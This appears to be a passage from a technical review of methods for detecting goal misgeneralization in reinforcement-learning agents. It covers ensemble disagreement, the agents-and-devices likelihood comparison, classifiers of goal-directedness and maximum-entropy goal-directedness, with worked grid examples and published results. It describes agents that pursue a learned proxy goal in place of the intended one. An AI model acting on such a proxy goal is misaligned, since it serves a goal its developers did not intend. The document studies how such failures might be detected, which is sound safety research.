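| Gaussian noise | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.825 |
| Impulse noise | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.830 |
| Motion blur | 0.897 | 0.859 | 0.834 |
| Pixelation | 0.823 | 0.634 | not reported |

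Noise became easier to detect as it increased, but blur and pixelation became harder to detect as they increased. This may be because severe blurring removes the details the networks would disagree about, so they all respond to the image in much the same way. If so, an agent could be unable to see the ball while its ensemble showed little disagreement.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses differences between critics to detect unfamiliar conditions in actor-critic agents. It also describes ways to train ensemble members to differ more where they have little data, because random starting weights alone may not make them different enough.

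Mittag and colleagues included an ensemble in their 2026 lunar-lander comparison, but its members predicted the next state rather than the value, so the results are only indirect evidence about critics. Averaged over nine kinds of disturbance, disagreement between the members had an AUC of 0.720 and ranked fourth. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of disturbed steps, it also flagged 64% of undisturbed steps on average.

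The best detector, with an AUC of 0.874, also used an ensemble, but it compared each member's prediction with the state that followed and used the smallest error as its score. When the networks all make the same mistake, their disagreement is low, but all of their predictions are far from what happens next. This may partly explain why checking the outcome worked better than checking agreement.

The detector based on prediction error had the better ranking but was slower to raise an alarm, taking 272 steps on average compared with 132 for disagreement. These averages count a missed disturbance as 334 steps, the maximum length of a disturbance. The researchers had set the threshold for prediction error at the highest value seen in held-out normal data, which made false alarms rare but delayed true ones.

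Disagreement also tended to rise late in undisturbed episodes. When Mittag and colleagues treated the last two-thirds of undisturbed episodes as if they were disturbed, disagreement and four other detectors had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.68. The 0.720 figure comes from comparing disturbed and undisturbed episodes at the same time step, which removes this effect. All the results come from one trained policy in one environment.

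### When every member learned the same proxy

An ensemble gives little warning if its members have all learned the same wrong goal. Suppose five critics were trained on the small grid with the goal always at (4,4), and all ignore the goal marker. In episode B, their estimates match as closely as in training until the agent enters (4,4). Disagreement may rise there because none of them has training data for that cell, but by then the agent has gone to the wrong place.

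Disagreement could also stay low in C and D, where the agent remains in cells close to its usual start. Critics that ignore the marker would give these cells the same values as before. The actor might still respond badly to the moved marker, since Langosco and colleagues showed that an actor and critic can learn different things even when they share part of a network. Disagreement would then be low in all four episodes and could not be used to identify the agents that had lost direction.

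CoinRun is a realistic example of the problem. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents trained with different random seeds, the numbers that set the starting weights and other random choices. Shah and colleagues replicated the result. The agents in an ensemble of this kind would probably all keep running right. Extra heads on a single network might be even less likely to help. If the shared layers don't represent the coin, as seems to have happened in Trinh and colleagues' agent, no head can respond to it.

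Separately trained agents do not always learn the same proxy. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line experiment in a smaller maze, with 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so an ensemble of them would usually agree.

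When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. Screens make yellow from red and green light, and the agents received red, green and blue as separate inputs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that some agents had learned to find the yellow line mainly through red and others mainly through green. Both worked equally well in training. The objects in the test determined whether an ensemble would reveal the difference.

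Most of the agents remained competent in the test with the green line. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Disagreement among such agents would be a false alarm for loss of direction, since each was heading efficiently to an object. The same could happen on the small grid if three critics assigned value to the old goal and two to the new one. At the start, the first three would predict 0.48 and the other two 0.73, a standard deviation of 0.12. That is almost nine times the spread in the familiar state above, even though an agent pursuing either goal would take a direct path.

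A small ensemble can also miss an unusual proxy. If agents are equally likely to learn either of two proxies, five independently trained agents will all learn the same one 6% of the time. If only one agent in ten learns the less common proxy, an ensemble of five will include no such agent 59% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that, among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. At that rate, an ensemble of ten would include such an agent about 2% of the time.

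*CoinRun* (2023) describes a more deliberate way to find alternatives. Its agent develops competing hypotheses about what earned the reward, and a person chooses between them using example images. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward because it receives none from the game. In one situation where a standard agent got stuck, this agent went back for the coin. The method requires access to the new levels and someone who knows the intended goal, and it changes the agent as well as diagnosing it.

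Prediction errors may reveal a mistake that all the critics share. In episode B, every critic predicts a reward of 1 on the last move, but no reward comes. An observer can calculate this error only if rewards are available during the test, and only after the last move, which is too late to stop the agent from reaching the wrong goal.

### Access and cost

None of the signals from the agent's own critic can be calculated from a trajectory alone.

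| Signal | Access needed | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value estimate | The critic and its usual range in training | One extra calculation per state |
| Prediction error | The critic, the discount factor and the rewards | A delay of one step |
| Separate ensemble | Several trained networks | Repeating the training for each member |
| Ensemble of heads | A network designed with several outputs | Little extra computation, but less variety |
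| Dropout | A network trained with dropout | Many calculations per state |
| Ensemble that predicts the next state | Recorded states and actions | Training the separate predictors |

An agent that chooses actions by their estimated values already produces those estimates. To get value estimates from an actor-critic agent, developers would have to keep the critic after training. An observer who wants to use prediction errors but has no access to the test rewards would have to assume what those rewards were.

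Training a separate agent for each ensemble member can take a lot of computing time. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours on a graphics processor for each training run, so ten full agents would take about 300 hours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train over 1,000 agents only after simplifying the maze, which cut each run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. Sedlmeier and colleagues instead used one agent with ten heads. Their dropout versions also used one agent, but had to run the network 40 or 80 times for each estimate.

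Mittag and colleagues tested detectors that did not need access to the agent's network. They fitted the detectors to 30 recorded episodes of normal behaviour, so an outside observer could use the same approach. An ensemble fitted this way can indicate that the environment has begun to respond differently, but if only the goal has moved, its predictions of the next state may be as accurate as before.

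## Comparing a goal-seeking explanation with a mechanical one

An observer who has only the agent's moves can test which of two kinds of explanation predicts them better. In a goal-seeking explanation, the agent has a goal and acts sensibly to achieve it. In a mechanical one, the agent follows a list of fixed reactions, such as "turn left at a wall".

The comparison goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considers in *Intentional Systems* (1971) how to predict the moves of a chess computer. Its opponent could work from the laws of physics or from the program, but both are impractical for a good machine. It is easier to assume that the computer wants to win, then work out its best move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He argues that attributing desires to the computer is justified when it helps someone predict what the computer will do, without claiming that the computer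 really has them.

Dennett also says that when such predictions fail, people first suppose that the other party lacks some information or wants something else, and give up the assumption of rationality only in extreme cases. Someone watching a failed episode can likewise look for another goal before deciding that the agent has none.

Some systems fit both kinds of explanation. We can say that a thermostat works to keep the room at a set temperature, or that it closes a switch when the room is cold. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that a goal adds something when it unites behaviour that a mechanical account would leave unconnected, such as the many ways an animal seeks food in response to different stimuli. This is a reason to test an agent from several starting points. In episode A, "always move right" explains the moves as well as "go to (4,0)" does. If the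 agent also reached (4,0) from a start at (2,3), it would have to move down as well as right, and "always move right" would not explain that.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe an agent by the goal it pursues, and a device by a fixed mapping from what it observes to what it does. Since the observer does not know which goal or which mapping to consider, the method averages over many of each:

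$$M_g(\tau) = \sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(\tau) \qquad M_d(\tau) = \sum_d w_d\,d(\tau)$$

Here $\pi_u(\tau)$ is the probability that an agent with goal $u$ would make the moves in trajectory $\tau$, and $d(\tau)$ is the same for device $d$. The weights $w$ are prior probabilities and add up to 1 in each sum. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

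$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{M_g(\tau)}{M_g(\tau) + M_d(\tau)}$$

The modelled agents are not perfect. At each step they choose one of the best moves for their goal with probability 1 − ε, and some other move with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. If $m$ of the $T$ moves were among the best, the result is

$$\pi_u(\tau) = \prod_{\text{best}} \frac{1}{k_t} \prod_{\text{other}} \frac{1}{4-k_t} \times \frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{m}^{-1}$$

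where $k_t$ is the number of equally good best moves at step $t$, out of four possible moves.

The devices observe only their own last move and the kind of cell ahead in that direction. Each combination of the two is a context. The device mixture learns from the moves seen so far. If a context has come up $n$ times and the system made a certain move in $a$ of them, the mixture predicts that move with probability $(a+1)/(n+4)$.

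Episode B illustrates the calculation. The only two goals considered are the test goal (4,0) and the old goal (4,4), each with a weight of 1/2. For an agent heading to (4,4), all eight moves are among the best available. Two moves are equally good in each of the first four cells, and one move is best in each of the last four, so the likelihood is (1/2)⁴ × 1/9 = 1/144. For an agent heading to (4,0), the likelihood is about 1 in 240,000. The agent mixture is the weighted average of the two, 0.0035.

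The first move has no predecessor, so it forms its own context and has a probability of 1/4 under the device mixture. The probability is 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 = 1/20 for the three moves up with open space ahead, 1/4 for the turn to the right at the top edge, and 1/20 for the last three moves to the right. The product is 1/6,400, or 0.00016. The probability that B comes from an agent is 0.0035/(0.0035 + 0.00016) = 0.96.

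Such small numbers are easier to compare as negative natural logarithms, measured in nats. A lower value means a better explanation of the episode. The table also gives the value for assuming that every move was a random choice among four, which is ln 4 = 1.39 nats per move.

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, in nats | 2.24 | 5.66 | 12.10 | 11.26 |
| Device, in nats | 5.08 | 8.76 | 11.07 | 7.94 |
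| Random moves, in nats | 5.55 | 11.09 | 11.09 | 11.09 |
| Probability of an agent | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

C and D are both classified as devices. In D, the device mixture quickly learns to reverse every move and assigns the episode 23 times the probability that random choice does. In C, it learns nothing useful and predicts the moves no better than random choice. The row for random moves is not part of the method, but an observer needs it to distinguish an agent that has started following a fixed rule from one that moves without any pattern.

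That row also connects the method to loss of direction. C and D both count as having lost direction, because the agent mixture predicts their moves worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues also build on Dennett's idea, but they compare goal-seeking with random action and do not include devices.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. For a system that ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation had a log loss of 18.0 nats and the agent explanation 37.5 (lower is better). Random choice would have given 34.7, so the device explanation predicted the moves much better than chance. A system that moved at random for 100 steps was also classified as a device, with a probability of 0.92, but the losses were 141.6 nats for the device explanation and 144.1 for the agent explanation. Both were worse than the 138.6 that random choice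 would have given.

The method favoured the goal-seeking explanation even when a system pursued its goal inefficiently. One system took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, yet describing it as an agent still took 11 nats less than describing it as a device. The balloon was hard to reach, so simple reactions were unlikely to produce even an inefficient route to it.

Changing goals was more of a problem. When a system headed for one balloon and then turned away to another, describing its moves took 92.1 nats if it was modelled as an agent with one fixed goal and 64.5 nats if it was modelled as a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the modelled agent to switch goals, with a probability that declines over time, and its total fell to 30.3 nats. At step 20 with four goals, each switch adds roughly 4.4 nats, about as much as three random moves. A system that changes goals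 once therefore still counts as an agent, but allowing switches doesn't help the agent model describe a system that changes goals every two or three moves.

### The formal definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues use the two mixtures to define goal misgeneralization. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it gets low reward in the test environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. Episode B meets both conditions. Episodes C and D meet only the first, so they count as capability failures.

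Taken literally, the definition includes some cases that don't involve a wrong goal. An agent that walks correctly around a long wall towards the test goal, but runs out of time, gets low reward and still looks like an agent, because the formula compares a mixture of all goals, including the intended one, with a mixture of all devices. The paper's informal description avoids this by requiring that the agent appear to optimise a different reward from the intended one. To apply that description, an observer would also have to estimate which goal the agent was pursuing.

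They checked the definition in a 20 by 20 gridworld with walls. No trained agent took part. The researchers constructed four kinds of trajectory to match the cases they wanted to distinguish:

- In the unchanged environment, the system takes a shortest path to the fixed training goal from a random start.
- For goal misgeneralization, it takes a shortest path to the training goal although the goal is now elsewhere.
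- For capability failure, it moves in random directions for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross the path it would have taken from its training start, which it then follows to the goal.
- For robust behaviour, it takes a shortest path to the goal wherever the goal is.

| Trajectory | Agent, in nats | Device, in nats | Probability of an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged environment | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
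| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classified all four as intended. But the device mixture's score was almost exactly 50 × ln 4 = 69.3 nats, which is the score for guessing 50 random choices among four moves. (The logarithms must be natural, because in base 2 the random moves would score 100 bits, and no method could reliably score 69 on them.) The device mixture had therefore found no rule in the moves. It beat the agent mixture because the agent mixture did slightly worse than chance, so the "device" verdict here means little more than that the moves were random.

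The two verdicts also differ greatly in strength. In the misgeneralization case, the agent explanation leads by about 16 nats, so reversing the verdict would take prior odds of 8 million to 1 in favour of devices. In the capability failure, prior odds of 14 to 1 in favour of agents would be enough to reverse it.

The test shows that the formula can separate shortest paths from random movement. It is weaker evidence about trained agents, which can also fail by getting stuck in one place or in a loop, because none of the constructed failures was a loop. Langosco and colleagues also left out the allowance for switching goals, so their version could classify an agent that switched goals halfway as a capability failure.

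### What a device can observe

The verdict depends on what the device can observe, since a device can react only to differences it detects. In Langosco and colleagues' test, the devices observed whether the cell ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal, while the agents knew their position and where the goal was. On the small grid, three choices of observation give these probabilities of an agent:

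| The device observes | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Its last move and the cell ahead | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Its own cell | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

D is classified as a device every time, because even a device that observes nothing can learn that the system only moves right and left. Against that device, C is classified as an agent. The device cannot find any pattern in two moves in each direction, and its log loss is 12.94 nats. The agent mixture has a lower loss, 12.10 nats, but random choice would do better than both, at 11.09. The 0.70 probability that C is an agent therefore comes from comparing two bad explanations, and is not evidence that the agent in C had a goal.

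Observing more does not help a device in B. The agent never enters the same cell twice, so a device that observes its own cell has no earlier visits to learn from and does no better than random choice on any move. Observing the cell helps only when there are repeated visits, in the same episode or in others.

Repetition can even reverse the result for B. Suppose the agent takes the same route to the old goal in several episodes, and the observer combines the moves into one long record. With the devices used by Orseau and colleagues, the agent explanation leads for up to seven copies, but the device explanation leads from the eighth copy on and is ahead by 25 nats after twenty. The modelled agent is equally likely to choose any of the equally good moves, so it should go up first in some episodes and right first in others. Always going up first therefore fits a mechanical explanation better,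 even though every move brings the agent closer to its goal.

Real policies are likely to have such habits, especially if they always take their most probable action. Calculating the probability of an agent separately for each episode avoids this problem but prevents the observer from using the evidence that several episodes share. Another solution would be to model agents that have both a goal and a consistent preference among equally good routes.

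### Priors and computing time

The list of goals, and the weight of each, can matter as much as the observations. With only the two corner goals, D has a 0.03 probability of coming from an agent. Adding "alternate between these two cells" as a third goal with equal weight raises this to 0.99. Even a weight of 0.3% for that goal would make the two explanations equally likely.

One principled way to choose the weights is to favour short descriptions. Orseau and colleagues suggest a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ for a goal or device that takes $\ell$ bits to describe in some programming language. A weight of 0.3% corresponds to a description of about 8 bits, so the conclusion about D could depend on how short a description of the alternation is in the chosen language.

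Any agent can also be described as a device with a limited increase in description length, because a device's program can contain a general planner together with a goal. A prior that penalises computing time makes such a device less probable, since its planning counts towards that time. But the agent explanation's planning is not penalised, and Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description.

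Langosco and colleagues accept that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. A computer can find the best moves for every goal on a grid, but in a video game, one option is to train an agent on each candidate goal and record how it behaves. At 30 hours per training run, as in their experiments, 400 goals (one for each cell of a 20 by 20 grid) would take 12,000 hours. Langosco and colleagues did not apply the formula to CoinRun or their mazes.

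Rajcic and Søgaard say that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into the division between agents and devices. Their example is two mice looking for the same cheese. If the first mouse moves away from it, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The second mouse's best move then depends on what it believes about the first's reasoning, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

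### Classifying whole policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid listing goals by training a classifier on examples. They generate some policies by choosing an action at random for every state, and others by assigning random rewards to the environment and finding a policy that is optimal or nearly so. Their measure of goal-directedness for a policy π is

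$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{optimised for random rewards})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random actions})} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the classifier's estimate that the policy came from the optimised group, if both groups are equally large. An estimate of 0.9 gives a score of 9.

Almost any policy can be justified by some set of rewards, so Xu and Rivera also use sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states. A policy that is good at collecting a few distant rewards should have to look further ahead. They use the same ratio to compare policies trained on sparse rewards with those trained on dense ones, where every state has a substantial reward.

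Their method scores a policy's actions in all states, so an observer who has only the eight moves of episode C could not apply it. The agents-and-devices method scores a single trajectory.

Their simplest experiment used 10,000 small generated environments with ten states and four actions, including one in each state that leaves the system where it is. The most useful clue for telling optimised policies from random ones was whether the policy stayed in one state forever, which optimised policies did less often. The number of other states within reach also helped. These clues could not separate sparse from dense rewards. They would also be of limited use in detecting oscillation, since the agent in D moves at every step.

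A harder test used Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi must collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on random rewards in 1% of states and 50 on random rewards in every state. Neural networks learned to separate the two groups well, and the researchers then tested a set of these classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of policies.

The classifiers labelled policies trained on the game's normal reward as dense-reward policies, although most of that reward comes from a single successful delivery. Xu and Rivera suggest that the random sparse rewards taught policies to circle back and collect the same reward repeatedly, which a delivery does not allow. If so, the classifiers had learned to recognise this circling rather than the pursuit of a distant goal in general.

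In a test closer to loss of goal-directed behaviour, the researchers changed the action in 70 to 80 states of trained Taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated these policies about as goal-directed as the originals. The researchers then swapped actions in pairs throughout each policy, keeping the taxi still wherever it had stood still before, and the ratings again did not change. They consider this strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often a policy stays in the same state, and describe the generalization results as inconclusive.

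The results with language models were more encouraging. A classifier learned to tell from a model's internal activity whether its training had used feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) or on only one random token per sequence. On models trained with a different set of maths problems, it ranked one-token feedback as the sparsest, followed by ten-token feedback and then full feedback. This shows that the type of feedback has a detectable effect on a model's internal activity, even when the training data changes, but the experiment did not test whether the models behaved in a more goal-directed way.

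Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a classifier can find goals inside a network, because very different networks can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying the task from the weights. They concede that this may partly reflect the classifiers they chose. Raw weights are also a harder starting point than the internal activity that Xu and Rivera used. In the Taxi experiment, the classifiers had the policy's actions as input and still missed the loops.

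## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In episode C, the agents-and-devices method could only choose between two explanations that were both worse than chance. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares a goal with random action instead. It represents the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The calculation has four steps:

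1. Work out every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve.
2. For each level, find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the agent's actions.
4. Subtract the score for predicting that all actions are equally likely.

Because the first step covers every level, an agent can get a positive score without being good at pursuing its goal. Taking the most random policy at each level means assuming nothing about the agent except how well it does. As a formula,

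$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} E_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{k}\right)\right]$$

where π is the agent's policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of policies from the second step, and k is the number of available actions. The average $E_\pi$ is over the situations that the agent's own behaviour leads to. Scores are in nats, as in the agents-and-devices calculations.

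### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and makes one move. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the most random policy with that expected utility also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side the cheese is on. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this policy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting left and right with equal probability gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

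A mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time. Its expected utility is 0, and the most random policy with that expected utility is a coin flip, so the mouse's MEG towards the cheese is 0. The rule "always turn right" would predict its behaviour perfectly, but that behaviour is no evidence that the mouse wants the cheese.

### Maximum causal entropy

The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended it to settings where information arrives step by step. "Causal" means that the entropy of each action depends only on what the agent knows when it acts.

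Maximising causal entropy differs from maximising ordinary entropy over whole trajectories only when the environment is partly random. As Gleave and Toyer explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), ordinary trajectory entropy also counts the environment's randomness, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose one action always leads to the same cell, another leads to one of two other cells at random, and all three cells are equally good. Maximising trajectory entropy makes the three outcomes equally likely, so the agent takes the uncertain action two-thirds of the time. Maximising causal entropy gives each action a probability of one half.

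Researchers first used causal entropy for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The method summarises the expert's trajectories by features, such as the average time spent on each kind of ground, and finds the most random policy with the same feature averages. It also learns a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum of the features is the inferred reward. Gleave and Toyer note that the policy gives every possible trajectory some probability, so the method can treat an expert's imperfect moves as random mistakes.

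Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that best explains the behaviour, whereas MEG measures how well a given reward explains it. MacDermott and colleagues could not just insert a known utility into the older method, because the result would depend on the utility's scale. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, the older method's average log probability is −0.13 with utilities of 1 and −1, and −0.018 with utilities of 2 and −2. Doubling the utilities would make the mouse seem more goal-directed, although its preferences and behaviour are the same.

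For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, doubling the utilities would instead lower the score above chance from 0.17 to −0.13, because the model with the larger utilities predicts almost no mistakes. MEG avoids both problems by fitting the scale of the utilities to the agent.

### Finding the best prediction

The fitted scale is the rationality parameter β, which sets how closely the modelled agent follows the utility function. For a single decision, the model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β rises, the best action becomes more likely. If β is negative, the worst action is the most likely.

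Gradient ascent can find the best β by repeatedly changing it in the direction that improves the result. The gradient is the agent's expected utility minus the model's, so β goes up if the agent does better than the model and down if it does worse. The table shows this for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, starting at β = 0 and adding the full gradient at each step.

| Step | β | Model's expected utility | Gradient | Score above chance |
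| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.063 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.020 | 0.192 |
| Limit | 0.693 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.193 |

The score has a single peak as β varies, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. For an agent that always takes the best action, β increases without limit while the score approaches a finite value.

When the agent makes several moves, an early move matters mainly for what it makes possible later. The model then uses soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last decision:

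$$Q_t(s,a) = E\left[u_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_{t+1}(s',a')\big)\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility gained at step t and s′ is the next state. At the last decision, Q is the expected utility. The model's policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ). Ordinary value iteration uses the value of the best next action in place of the logarithmic term. That term equals the average value of the next action under the model's policy plus 1/β times the policy's entropy, and it approaches the value of the best action as β grows.

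For example, an agent in a corridor makes two moves, each left or right, and gains a utility of 1 only if both are to the right. With β = 2, an agent that has already moved right moves right again with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. After moving left, it can no longer gain the utility, so both moves are equally likely. The soft value is ½ ln(e² + 1) = 1.06 after a first move to the right and ½ ln 2 = 0.35 after a first move to the left, so the agent first moves right with probability 0.81. Under the model, the probability of two moves to the right is therefore 0.81 × 0.88 = 0.71.

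In an environment without randomness, the calculation is simpler because the model gives each complete sequence of moves a probability proportional to exp(β × total utility). The corridor has four possible sequences, one with a utility of 1 and three with a utility of 0, so the probability of the successful one is e²/(e² + 3), which is again 0.71.

### A simplified version for the four episodes

The four episodes on the small grid allow a simpler calculation, which treats each move as a separate choice between getting closer to a given cell and getting further from it. This is the mouse calculation repeated for every move. If p is the share of the n moves that bring the agent closer, the score is

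$$n\,\big(\ln 2 - H(p)\big), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This two-outcome version simplifies full MEG. It leaves out planning ahead, assumes that a random move is equally likely to lead closer to the goal or further from it, and treats one episode as if it showed the agent's whole policy.

| Cell taken as the goal | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test goal (4,0) | 2.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
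| Old goal (4,4) | 2.77 | 5.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre (2,2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start (0,0) | 2.77 | 5.55 | 0 | 0 |

All four moves in A lead towards both the test goal and the old goal, so A scores 4 ln 2 = 2.77 for each. All eight moves in B lead towards the old goal, so B scores 8 ln 2 = 5.55 for that goal. B's score is twice A's only because the episode is twice as long.

C and D end where they started, so half of their moves lead towards any given cell and half lead away. H(½) is ln 2, so both score 0 for all 25 cells, not just the four in the table. The same is true of every closed path on an open grid, including a patrol around a block of cells and a trip to fetch an object and bring it home. It also holds with walls if the observer measures distance along the open path and the agent never bumps into anything.

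As with net displacement, splitting the trip at the point where the agent picks up the object corrects the score, raising it to 5.55, while splitting C or D in the middle changes nothing.

However, a different utility function can explain D. If the utility rewards every move between (0,0) and (1,0), all eight moves in D are rewarded, and D's two-outcome score is 5.55, as high as B's. Only four of the eight moves in C are rewarded, so C still scores 0.

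Full MEG leads to similar conclusions but different numbers. We can compute them with the shortcut for environments without randomness if we assume that the agent would repeat the same episode every time, that a move into the edge leaves it where it is, and that no cell ends the episode early. Of the 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight moves, 70 end at (4,4). The best model for that goal spreads its probability evenly over these 70, so B scores ln(65,536/70) = 6.84. D scores 8 ln 4 = 11.09 for the alternation utility, because no other sequence satisfies it fully. If that utility were on the list, the oscillating agent would count as more goal-directed than the one that walked to the old goal.

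Full MEG also gives C a positive score if the goal is to be at (0,0) when time runs out. Of the 65,536 sequences, 8,820 end there, so both C and D score ln(65,536/8,820) = 2.01. The two-outcome version gives zero because it scores each move by whether it approaches a cell. Scoring only the final position gives some credit to any agent that ends in an unusual place, whatever it did on the way.

### Bounds and scale

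MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is never negative, since the most random policies always include one that acts completely at random. The maximum is the sum of ln k over all decisions. An agent reaches this maximum by following the best policy when there is only one. There are 70 equally short paths to (4,4), so B's score of 6.84 is well below the maximum of 11.09, even though the agent could not have done better.

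Multiplying the utility by a nonzero number or adding a constant to it does not change MEG. The multiplier can be negative, so an agent that minimises a utility scores the same as one that maximises it. In the table, A and B score as highly for the start cell as for the old goal because every move leads away from the start.

MacDermott and colleagues defend giving avoidance a positive score by saying that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the agent's result on a utility function is an accident. For anyone who wants to count avoidance as negative, they suggest multiplying the score by −1 when the agent does worse than random. The unsigned score seems better for detecting loss of direction, since an agent that consistently flees from something is still acting purposefully. An observer who wants to know whether the agent still pursues the intended goal needs the sign.

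They also prove that MEG is 0 for any utility the agent cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this zero does not mean the same as other zeros. If there is no cheese in the grid, every way of moving scores 0 for getting cheese, even the most determined search. They add a case in which the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it moves. Whether its moves affect the utility then depends on how the observer describes the situation.

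The objection matters for distribution shifts that make the goal unreachable. If a test level no longer contains the object the agent was looking for, a score of zero for that object is not evidence that the agent has stopped being goal-directed. The observer should first check what score the best possible agent would get in that level.

If an agent's actions can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, its MEG towards that state is at least as high as its MEG towards the outcome, provided that any utility function over the state is allowed. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent with goals for next week must also appear goal-directed with respect to tomorrow. An agent that is halfway along a route when the episode ends can therefore still have a high MEG towards its position at that point.

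### When the utility is unknown

An observer often doesn't know what an agent might want. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues take a class of utility functions and use the highest MEG that any of them achieves. In the mouse example, the scale of the utility function doesn't matter, so there are effectively only three possibilities: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers to avoid it, or is indifferent.

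For larger problems, a neural network represents the utility. The algorithm adjusts β as before and also adjusts the network's weights, using the difference between the agent's behaviour and the model's. This search may not find the best utility, so its result is a lower bound on the true maximum.

MacDermott and colleagues define utilities over states, excluding the agent's actions, so that not every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. They mention penalising complicated utilities as an alternative.

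On a grid, leaving out the actions only partly works because each cell the agent enters usually reveals its last move. If utilities rise steeply along the cells of B's route, that route becomes the single best one, and B's score rises from 6.84 to the maximum of 11.09. The extra 4.25 nats reflect the observer's knowledge of the route, not stronger evidence that the agent wanted to reach (4,4).

No utility that depends only on the current cell makes D the only best sequence. If one of D's two cells is worth more, an agent does better to stay there by pushing against the edge. If they are worth the same, staying in either is as good as alternating. The alternation utility therefore has to depend on the previous cell or the time step as well, so whether the observer includes time in the state affects how goal-directed an oscillating agent appears.

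### Results in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff that runs along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one extra square upwards. The reward is 10 in a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment they enlarged the goal region from one square to four and calculated the MEG of the best policy for each version, both for the true reward and for the best utility a neural network could find.

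| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

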